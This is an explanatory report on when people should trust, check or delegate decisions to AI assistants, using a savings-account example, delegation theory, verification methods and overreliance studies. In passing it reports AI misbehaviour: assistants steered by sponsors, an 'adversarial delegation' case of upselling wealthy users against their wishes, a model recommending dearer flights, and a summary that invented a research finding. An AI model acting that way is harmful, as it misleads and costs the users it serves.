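The 95% came from tests on similar questions, and those tests may not have involved a sponsor. Suppose the saver thinks there is a 10% chance that some other interest has steered this answer, judging from who runs the assistant and how it responds to changes in the question. Suppose too that a steered answer is right only 40% of the time. The probability that the answer is right falls to

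0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895

which is just below the 90% threshold. Acting unchecked is now worth −50p. The £5 check, which wasn't worthwhile before, is now the better choice at £3.95. In fact, a chance of steering of just over 1% would be enough to make it better than acting unchecked.

This assumes that the check catches steered answers as well as ordinary mistakes, but looking up both rates on the banks' websites may confirm every statement in a steered answer. If the check catches all the ordinary mistakes but none of the steered answers, the saver still acts on a wrong answer 6% of the time, and the £5 check is worse than doing nothing.

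| Choice | No steering | 10% chance of steering, check catches all errors | 10% chance of steering, check misses steered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act unchecked | £5.00 | −£0.50 | −£0.50 |
| Check for £1 | £8.50 | £7.95 | £2.55 |
| Check for £5 | £4.50 | £3.95 | −£1.45 |
| Set the answer aside | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they count every wrong answer as a £90 loss. Ordinary mistakes sometimes cost the saver little, as when an assistant confuses two accounts that pay nearly the same rate. But a sponsor has more reason to pay for recommendations that bring in a lot of money, and some of that money comes from the user. If a steered mistake costs £200 instead of £90, acting on an answer without checking it is worth −£7.10.

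The classic threshold assumes that the loss from an error doesn't depend on how likely the error is. Steering can break this assumption by making mistakes both more likely and more expensive for the same people. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes one way this could happen, which it calls adversarial delegation. A personal assistant learns about users' finances to help them, then recommends more expensive things to those it infers are wealthy, even if they have asked it not to. The definition requires only that the average price of its recommendations rises with the user's wealth, whether or not the assistant intends this. GPT-3.5 Turbo did something similar in the flight experiments. For a saver with a large lump sum, both the chance of steering and the cost of a mistake could be higher than average.

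People with little money can face the same problem. *Just Ask for a Table* notes that neither comparison tables nor comparison sites solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, such as payday loans. A saver who suspects steering should therefore base the estimated loss in steered cases on the worst recommendation that a sponsor would plausibly pay for.

### Delegating every decision or only one kind

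So far the saver has read the answer before deciding what to do with it. People also hand over decisions without knowing what the adviser will choose, as when they let an investment manager run their savings. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is rational to delegate to an AI in this way. They consider the accuracy of the AI's beliefs, its alignment with the user's values, and its reach (the options and problems it has access to). They argue that perfect alignment can't be a general requirement, because people sensibly delegate to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay.

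They start with an adviser who wants exactly what the user wants and differs only in what it believes. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, had already worked out when a user should let such an adviser make any decision at all. They proved that this is rational exactly when the user "totally trusts" the adviser, a technical term for the following condition:

E_π[*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*

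Here E(*X*) is the adviser's estimate of *X*, and E_π is the user's. If the user learns that the adviser's estimate is at least *t*, the user's estimate must also be at least *t*. For example, if *X* is how much more B will earn than A, a saver who learns that the adviser expects at least £100 must also expect at least £100.

To see why delegation requires this, suppose the saver would expect only £80 from *X* after learning that the adviser expected £100 or more. If the choice were between *X* and a guaranteed sum just under £100, the adviser would choose *X* whenever it expected at least £100 from it. By the saver's own estimate, those choices would bring in only £80 on average, so the saver should not delegate the decision. Dorst and colleagues also proved that total trust is equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own, on any reasonable measure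 of accuracy.

Hardly anyone could satisfy this requirement for a chatbot, since it covers every quantity from interest rates to tomorrow's weather. But the user can limit it to one kind of question. Dorst and colleagues note that most deference is limited in this way. For example, people defer to a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas.

It can make sense to defer to someone on one kind of question even if you don't fully agree with their answers to it. The LessWrong post *local trust* gives the example of a forecaster who always puts the chance of rain at 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. You initially think rain is 40% likely. If you heard that her forecast was exactly 75%, you would put the chance of rain at 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident. If you heard only that her forecast was 75% or 100%, you would put the chance at 75%. Suppose you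 could let her decide whether to take a bet that is worth taking only if rain is more than 72% likely. She would accept it at a forecast of 75%, when you would refuse, but she would also accept it at 100%. You expect rain in 75% of the cases where she accepts, so letting her decide is still worthwhile. It would be better still to hear her forecast and then decide using your own estimate, as people who read an assistant's answer usually can.

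Delegating everything becomes much harder to justify when the adviser also wants different things. Herrmann and colleagues prove that it requires near-perfect alignment. Once the user has learned what the adviser believes and wants, the adviser must prefer one option to another whenever the user does. "Every decision" includes choices between just two options, so if the adviser would rank even one pair the wrong way round, the user would do better to keep that choice. (The proof assumes a sufficiently varied set of options and an adviser who is certain of its own beliefs and values.)

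An adviser with a small bias can still be useful when the options differ by much more than the bias. If an adviser treats a commission from account A's bank as worth £20 of the saver's money, it will recommend A wrongly only when A is worse by less than £20. If the accounts usually differ by hundreds of pounds, this bias rarely changes the recommendation, and the adviser's knowledge of the market may be worth much more than the bias costs the saver. Someone who delegated every financial decision to this adviser would eventually face choices close enough for the bias to change the recommendation. A bias can also be large compared with what is at stake, as it was in the models that recommended flights at nearly twice the price.

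### An informed adviser with a bias

Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which a bias outweighs better information. A person can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. The average is 2, so someone deciding alone should open it.

An adviser can rule out one of the two amounts that aren't in the box. If it rules out −5, the box must hold 3 or 8, which average 5.5, so the person should open it. If it rules out 3, the other two amounts average 1.5, so the person should still open it. If it rules out 8, the other two average −1, so the person should leave the box shut and score 0. An adviser who wants what the person wants therefore earns them an average of (5.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3, or about 2.33 points.

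The adviser in the example has a bias that the person can't see. Opening the box either adds 4 points to the adviser's own score or subtracts 3, with equal probability.

| Who decides | When they open the box | Person's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | Always | 2.00 |
| Informed, aligned adviser | Unless 8 is ruled out | 2.33 |
| Informed adviser who gains 4 by opening | Always | 2.00 |
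| Informed adviser who loses 3 by opening | Only if −5 is ruled out | 1.83 |
| Informed adviser, either bias equally likely | Depends on the bias | 1.92 |

The person should decide alone, since 2.00 is more than 1.92. An adviser who is too keen to open the box wastes its information, and one who is too reluctant misses good chances. (The paper compares scores instead of payoffs. Its printed total for the adviser's gains is 32/12, but the entries in its own table add up to 43/12. Correcting this narrows the gap without changing the verdict.)

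The decision in this example is close, and small changes reverse it. An adviser who gained less than 1 point by opening the box, or lost less than 1.5, would make the same choices as an aligned one. If there were more than a 20% chance that the adviser had no bias, the person should delegate after all.

What the person asks for also matters. If they hear only the biased adviser's recommendation and are free to ignore it, they gain nothing from it. Even when it recommends leaving the box shut, the average amount inside is 0.25, so they should open it anyway. But if the adviser truthfully reports which amount it ruled out, the person can decide for themselves and earn the full 2.33. Similarly, a saver who suspects a bias may do better to ask for each account's rates and conditions than to ask which account to choose. An assistant can still steer the saver by choosing which conditions to mention.

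### What the adviser can reach

An adviser who knows no more than the user may still have access to better options. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the user and adviser have the same beliefs and want the same things, but the user can choose only from three boxes, while the adviser may also get two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, the user averages 0.67 points alone and 1.90 by delegating. The user should therefore be willing to give the adviser up to 1.23 points, and would also accept a bias that lowered their average by less than that.

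The main benefit of using an assistant to choose a savings account could be that it considers more options. A saver who would have compared two well-known banks might hear about a building society that pays more than either. Even if the assistant steers the saver slightly, its pick from a hundred accounts could be better than an honest pick from two. But having more options can also make things worse, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge, because some of them may be much worse than those the saver already knew about. An assistant could find risky products that the saver would never have considered.

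Keeping the final decision protects the saver less than it seems to, because a saver who picks freely from an assistant's shortlist of three accounts has already let the assistant choose those three. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), on AI advice to managers, uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A system that chooses which options to present and how to describe them can gain real authority even if a manager signs off every decision.

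### When the probabilities are uncertain

The calculations so far assume that the probability is exactly 95%, but a saver might only be able to say that it is somewhere between 85% and 98%. Acting unchecked is then worth anything from −£5 to £8. Checking for £1 is better across the whole range, so the saver doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the check costs £5, the best choice depends on the true probability. A cautious saver would still check, because acting could be as much as £8.50 worse than checking (at 85%), while checking would be at most £3.20 worse than acting (at 98%).

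*Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a more extreme case, in which someone knows what might happen but has no probabilities for it, and the agent they might delegate to always wants a higher number than they do. If they must pick a fixed rule, the choice is essentially between giving the agent full discretion and giving it none. They can do better by partly randomising how much discretion to give, because this hedges against the possibilities they can't rank. The best rule sets a default and, when it lets the agent depart from that default, requires the departure to be larger than a certain gap. These results also hold if the person doesn't know how large the agent's bias is. A saver is unlikely to randomise a decision about an account, but an organisation that uses an assistant every day could vary how much freedom the assistant has.

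### Repeated decisions

A check that isn't worthwhile for one question may be worthwhile for someone who will ask many more, because it also gives evidence of how reliable the assistant is. Suppose the saver thinks an assistant is right either 91% or 99% of the time on a certain kind of question, and that the two are equally likely. The average is 95%, so a single £5 check costs 50p more than it saves. They would check every answer if they knew the true figure was 91%, and none if they knew it was 99%, so knowing the figure would be worth about £1.55 per question.

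Thirty checks would cost £15 more than acting on the same 30 answers unchecked, and the number of errors would usually show which figure was closer to the truth. The saver would recover the cost after about a dozen more questions, but someone choosing one savings account may never ask that many. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* also found that models sometimes saved money at first by choosing an option that taught them less, and made worse decisions later.

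Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating repeated delegation as a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns from experience which slot machine pays best. In their preliminary simulations, a standard method for such problems moved towards the best choice of when to delegate. They add that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. It also works only if the user eventually learns how each decision turned out, which a saver steered into account A may never do.

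### Advisers without consistent preferences

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the user and the adviser both maximise expected utility, meaning that each has consistent preferences and chooses the option with the best average result. They accept that AI systems may not work this way, and researchers disagree about how closely current models fit this assumption.

Some results suggest that models are fairly consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies, and fitted a single ranking to each model's choices in each area. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. But the paper also reports a gap between these stated preferences and how the models behave.

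Consistency also seems to depend on how researchers test for it. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) took statements from an earlier study that had found coherent preferences, and strengthened or weakened the main consideration in each. The models were less coherent than the earlier study had claimed, and written reasoning appeared to affect coherence more than model size did. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), the choices of five models fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of 60 sets of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets.

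Random variation in the answers might explain some of this, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that it wasn't enough. If a model has one ranking plus some noise, and it usually prefers A to B and B to C, then it should prefer A to C at least as often as it prefers A to B, and at least as often as it prefers B to C. Every model tested broke this rule more often than such noise could explain.

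*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the saver's situation. Developers increasingly have an assistant estimate how much a user would pay for something, then choose on the user's behalf. When six models made such estimates for flights, flats and hotels, no single set of preferences could reproduce them, and the inconsistencies were large.

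This doesn't strengthen the case for delegating everything. Herrmann and colleagues argue that if full delegation requires near-perfect alignment even when the adviser is consistent and its reasoning is easy to follow, it can only be harder to justify when the adviser is opaque and inconsistent. The simple threshold is less affected, because it depends on how often the answers are right and not on the assistant's objectives. But a user can't safely assume that a bias they measured in one situation will hold in another. An assistant that ignores a £20 commission when comparing savings accounts may still favour the same sponsor when the user asks about a mortgage.

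## Checking an answer, and answers that cannot be checked

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise one of his own research papers. The summary included the false claim that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, and it also got the year wrong. As Illingworth explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026), he and a colleague had run poetry workshops with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol and analysed what the participants wrote about environmental change. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper.

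Illingworth noticed the error only because the paper was his. The summary was well written, and a precise figure makes a sentence look as if someone has checked it. Another reader would have had to check the summary, and the available checks differ in how much effort they take and which errors they catch.

### Opening the source

Illingworth now asks for the source of every number, and of every statement he intends to repeat, and he opens each source. He estimates this takes about two minutes for a number, perhaps ten if he reads the surrounding material. For the poetry paper, searching the text for "27" would have been enough.

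He also asks the assistant to quote the exact sentence that supports each claim. This makes checking faster, because the reader can search the page for that sentence. The quotation counts as evidence only after they find it, since a model can invent a quotation as easily as a reference.

Illingworth says he has almost stopped getting references to papers that don't exist. He now gets summaries that claim more than the source does, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. He cites a 2025 study of 4,900 summaries by ten models, most of which generalised more broadly than the original texts. In one part of the study, three models' summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations as experts' summaries of the same articles. A reader who checks only that the source exists and is about the right subject will miss this kind of error.

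The saver could confirm in two minutes on the bank's page that account A pays 4.5%. The end of the bonus may be listed further down, in the account's terms, so the saver might need the full ten minutes to find it. Even then, the saver will not learn from that page whether another bank has a better account.

### Asking again in a new conversation

Asking the same question again takes a few seconds and shows how much the answer depends on chance. When Kalai and colleagues withheld every answer that Gemini 3 Pro changed the second time, about 87% of the remaining answers were right, up from about 72%. But the model repeated about a third of its wrong answers, so this check missed them.

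*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) describes two methods from 2023 that use repetition. Self-consistency generates several answers to a problem and keeps the most common one. SelfCheckGPT uses disagreement between repeated answers to identify claims that may be false.

A difficulty with free text is that two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford addressed this in 2024 with a method called semantic entropy. Their system sampled several answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups:

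*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers give 4.2% as B's rate, however they word it, *H* is 0. If eight give 4.2% and two give 3.7%, *H* is about 0.72. If all ten give different rates, *H* is about 3.3. A high value is a warning that the model may be making the answer up.

A low value is less informative, because the method finds errors that vary from one attempt to the next and misses those that the model makes every time. When ChatGPT twice gave Jenkin the old deposit protection limit, the repetition made the figure look more dependable than it was.

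### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. How much its agreement is worth depends mainly on how often the two models make the same mistake, which a user can't see.

The table compares two hypothetical cases, each with 1,000 questions and two models that are each right 90% of the time. In the first case, the models' errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. In the second case, when the first model is wrong, the second repeats its error 60% of the time and is right the other 40%.

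| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only one right | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 9 | 0 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1 | 60 |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is right | 810/811, or 99.9% | 860/920, or 93.5% |

If the two models' errors are independent, asking the second model exposes 99 of the first one's 100 errors and reduces the chance of error from one in ten to about one in 800. If the models share many of their errors, it exposes only 40 and reduces the chance of error to about one in 15.

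In both columns, when the two models give different answers, the chance that the first is right falls from 90% to about 50%. The saver should then look for better evidence instead of choosing whichever answer sounds more convincing.

Measurements suggest that shared errors are common, although their frequency varies greatly between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gave models the multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. Among the questions that at least one of two models got wrong, it counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. The share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across the four pairs it shows in detail. The equivalent figures for the table above are 0.5% with independent errors (1 in 190) and 43% with shared ones (60 in 140), so the worst of the four pairs was about as bad as the pessimistic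 example. The comparison is rough, because real pairs are not all 90% accurate and two models can easily pick the same wrong option by chance when there are few options.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure can't directly replace the 60% in the example, because it leaves out questions the second model got right. If the second model also got half of the questions the first got wrong incorrect, and chose the same wrong option in 87% of those, it would repeat about 43% of the first model's errors. Agreement would then raise the probability of a right answer from 90% to about 95%.

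On the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but someone who didn't already know the answers couldn't have told which one to believe.

A user can improve the odds somewhat by choosing the second model carefully. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors than other pairs. More accurate models also shared more errors. Consulting two leading models may therefore help less than their individual accuracy would suggest, but a second leading model is still a better choice than a poor one that makes different mistakes.

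### Consulting an independent source or an expert

A source is independent if it wouldn't be wrong for the same reason as the assistant. The bank meets this condition, and calling it probably takes less time than comparing several chatbots.

An expert can also notice what an answer leaves out. An adviser who knows savings accounts would ask whether A's rate includes a bonus even if the answer gave no hint of one, just as Illingworth could reject the claim about memory without looking anything up. Of the checks described so far, asking an expert is the most likely to expose an omission, if the expert has no stake in the choice.

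But even experts can struggle to find a model's mistakes. In First Proof, mathematicians set research-level problems to test whether AI systems could produce correct proofs. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the first round had shown how hard the results could be to check. Some mistakes were ones that no person who understood the terminology would make, so a reviewer looking for typical human errors may miss them. For the second round, the team planned to hire mathematicians as anonymous reviewers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's attempts at all ten problems, also acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

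### Running code and verifying proofs

If the answer is a program, the user can run it. Suppose the assistant writes one that compares the two accounts over five years. The saver can test it on a case they can work out by hand, such as £10,000 at 4.2% for one year, which should give £10,420. This would expose a mistake in the interest formula. But if the program wrongly applies A's 4.5% to all five years, its arithmetic will still be correct. It will pass the test, run without errors and show A finishing ahead, with £12,462 compared with B's £12,284.

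A formal proof is the most rigorous check of this kind. Lean is a programming language for writing a mathematical statement and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Readers don't have to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it, so this check is especially useful when a language model wrote the proof.

Writing formal proofs used to take too much work for most research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to translate the 166-page paper into Lean, or 800 hours a page. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Cook's estimate depends on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort to translate as a page of an undergraduate textbook, but even if the estimate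 is ten times too high, people would still need about 13,000 hours.

The following month, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most were the unedited work of an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

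Some did. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. According to Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the three came from a group that had no Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others. (Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.)

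Hardly anyone could have read most of the 722 manuscripts by then, so the three withdrawals do not establish an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that Lean has not verified.

### What a formal proof leaves to a human

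Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to judge whether this is the statement anyone meant to prove, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out.

A formal statement can differ from the claim it is meant to express in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that account A never falls behind account B. They write the balances in whole pounds as natural numbers and state that A's balance minus B's is always at least 0. Lean will immediately accept a proof of this, but it would accept the same proof if A were empty. A reader who saw only that Lean had verified the theorem would wrongly conclude that A never falls behind B.

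In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a contributor announced a website of proofs about number sequences from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. He had taken the formal statements unchanged from earlier work and warned that some might not match the intended conjecture. He thought most were probably fine but asked readers to check before using them.

A formal proof can also differ from the paper that comes with it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code probably represents a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. People can still use the theorem if the code does represent a solution, but anyone who studies the paper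 to learn the method is reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results, each with a formal proof, and said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

### Advice, forecasts and research beyond the user

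Many questions, including part of the saver's, have no answer that anyone can look up or prove. The saver can check both rates, the length of the bonus and the arithmetic, but can't look up how much they would mind having to switch accounts in a year. Separating these parts helps, because a mistake in a checkable part may be enough to overturn the advice.

A user can check a forecast only once the outcome is known, which is too late to help them decide whether to rely on it. A saver who wants to know whether interest rates will fall next year might ask three models and average the replies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

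If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as good as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The saver would get a slightly better forecast by asking three models, but should not take their agreement as much of a sign that it is right.

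A research question beyond the user's ability has a right answer too, and perhaps a proof, but the user can't tell whether the proof works. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. When the writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October results, it called at least one of them "a serious hallucination". It may have found a real error or failed to follow a stronger model's argument, and a user who can't judge the proof can't tell which.

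Checking an answer takes time, even for a qualified reader. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his specialty. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. He expects mathematicians to need time to accept the results.

### Grading a recommendation by its stability

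When there is no right answer to compare with, a user can still check whether a recommendation stays the same after changes that shouldn't affect it. Vardi and Sedoc turned this idea into a grading system in September 2026. Their system aims to measure what they call *epistemic warrant*, the range of circumstances in which a recommendation has support. They can't observe this directly, so they estimate it by asking a model to choose between two options and then running four kinds of test.

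They first repeat the question ten times unchanged. Next they reword it without changing the decision, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking which is worse. Then they make the circumstances more specific, and finally they broaden them or move to related ones.

| Result | Grade |
|---|---|
| The choice changes when they repeat or reword the question | No warrant |
| It survives that, but changes in some more specific case | Conditional warrant |
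| It survives that too, but changes in some broader or related case | Basic warrant |
| It never changes | Strong warrant |

Suppose again that A pays 4.5% for a year and 2.25% afterwards, and B pays 4.2% throughout. The saver asks which is better for money they will leave alone for several years, and the assistant recommends B. It should still recommend B if they specify three years or five, and switch to A if they ask about money they will need within a year. If it does both, its recommendation of B has basic warrant. If the original question had not mentioned a period, needing the money within a year would be one of its more specific cases, and B would have only conditional warrant. This means the saver should settle how long they will leave the money alone before following the advice.

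Vardi and Sedoc graded seven models' answers to 100 everyday questions that had no easily verifiable answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest recommendations with no warrant (25) and the most with strong warrant (36). Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, had 81 with no warrant. Those 81 answers weren't necessarily bad, since a model may reasonably change its choice between two almost equally good options.

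The grades did not simply track the models' confidence. Two models said they were 100% confident about whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both failed the first two kinds of test. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but it never changed its choice.

Vardi and Sedoc tested whether the grades were meaningful on 40 more questions for which experts had set the correct grade in advance. Average grades rose in the expected order for all six models in this test, and the trend was statistically significant for five. But even GPT-5.6 Sol matched the expected grade exactly only 60% of the time. Among the 100 everyday questions, those with better grades also had more agreement among people who answered independently, a statistically significant result for six of the seven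 models.

Agreement among people is a weak measure of whether an answer is correct. Asked whether coal or solar power does more environmental harm for the same amount of energy, participants split about 64% to 36%, although the question has a fairly clear answer. A grade that perfectly predicted popular opinion would still be wrong whenever popular opinion was wrong.

A wrong recommendation can still be stable. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could get strong warrant for everything. If an operator had told an assistant to recommend A, it would choose A however the saver worded the question. A model that had learned something false might do the same. If the recommendation fails the first two kinds of test, that is good evidence that the saver shouldn't rely on it as it stands. Passing them shows only that neither random variation nor wording seems to explain the recommendation.

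A model can also pass by chance. One that changes its choice 5% of the time will still give the same choice in all ten repetitions about 60% of the time. The full procedure needs around 30 queries for each recommendation, so it makes more sense for a developer or employer to build it into a system than for the saver to do it by hand. The saver can get part of the benefit by trying the two or three changes most likely to matter to them.

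### Debates and critiques

A user could also have two models debate the question, each defending a different answer, with a less expert judge deciding between them. Debate is attractive because each side benefits from exposing what the other leaves out. For example, a model defending account B would help its case by pointing out that account A's bonus ends.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in experiments with 507 people (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

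Judges chose the right one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. The gain was statistically significant, but guessing would be right half the time. Pooling several judges' decisions by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

In a comparison condition, judges questioned a single model that argued for one answer, much as the saver questions one assistant. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This condition was harsher than ordinary use because the researchers told the model to defend the false statement in half the sessions, and a real assistant would usually be right more than half the time.

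AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may have been due to chance. Asking a cheaper model to decide which of two stronger models is right could therefore make the decision worse.

Earlier results were mixed too. As Carro and colleagues summarise them, debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A 2026 study they cite found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

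A critique is simpler, since one model lists the faults in another's answer. OpenAI reported in 2024 that people who reviewed ChatGPT's code with help from a model called CriticGPT did better than unassisted reviewers 60% of the time. Code suits this method well because a reviewer can run the program to check whether a reported bug is real. There is less evidence for other kinds of answer. In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted slightly fewer wrong answers when they were shown arguments for and against an answer, but the difference may have been due to chance.

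All of these experiments had to use questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judges. The results may not carry over to questions without known answers. If scientists have settled a question, the training text of the model defending the right answer probably included their arguments. On an open question, both models may be unable to identify the right answer, and the more persuasive one may win. Debate also seems to need debaters that are better than the judge at recognising right answers, which nobody can measure when those answers are unknown.

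The benefit of reading a debate may not extend even to a related question. Carro and colleagues also had people read a debate on one subtopic and then answer a question about a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after, but the reported *p*-value is 1.0, so the result gives no good reason to think the debate caused the improvement. Carro and colleagues nevertheless present it as evidence that the benefit transfers.

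A debate or critique is safest to use when it leads the judge to something they can check. If the model defending B says that A's rate falls to 2.25% after a year, the saver can look for the bonus in A's terms and doesn't have to decide which model argued better.

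## How people rely on AI answers and what improves it

Someone who knows how to check an AI's answer may not bother, or may check it and still believe something false. To measure how people rely on AI answers, researchers record a person's own answer to a question, show them the AI's answer, and then ask again. They can then count the wrong AI answers the person accepted (overreliance) and the right ones the person rejected (underreliance).

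### Counting both errors

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an assistant that is right on 80 of them. The person accepts 76 of the 80 right answers, but also 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Assistant right (80 questions) | Assistant wrong (20 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Person gave the same answer from the start | 50 | 6 |
| Person switched to the assistant's answer | 26 | 9 |
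| Person kept a different answer | 4 | 5 |
| Total accepted | 76 (95%) | 15 (75%) |

The person rejects 5% of the right answers but accepts 75% of the wrong ones. They finish with 81 correct answers, the 76 they accepted and the 5 where they rightly disagreed. That is only one more than the 80 they would have had by accepting everything.

You can't tell this from their overall acceptance rate of 91%. Another person could accept all 80 right answers and 11 of the 20 wrong ones, and finish with 89 correct. Someone who accepted 71 right answers and all 20 wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate but finish with 71 correct.

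This person's first answers show that they would have got 64 questions right alone. The assistant led them to correct 26 mistakes and abandon 9 right answers. They had already made the other 6 mistakes before seeing its answer. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) counts helpful and harmful switches this way. Its participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI's analysis. That gain could come from about 12 helpful switches per 100 answers and no harmful ones, or from about 22 helpful and 10 harmful, so it's worth reporting both numbers.

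*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that a language model's answer can be partly right or a matter of opinion, so real answers don't always fit the table. The steered answer about accounts A and B contains only true statements, but a researcher studying whether it harmed the saver would have to count it as wrong.

People may also have no answer of their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) asked people six questions about films, chosen because people would find them hard and a language model would probably invent answers. Only some participants could consult a model. AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. A test that requires everyone to choose an answer would not detect this effect.

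### Following wrong answers

According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Klingbeil and colleagues found in 2024 that people followed AI advice against clear evidence, even when this harmed them or others. More recent experiments have examined whether people learn to stop following a source that keeps being wrong.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been withdrawn, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

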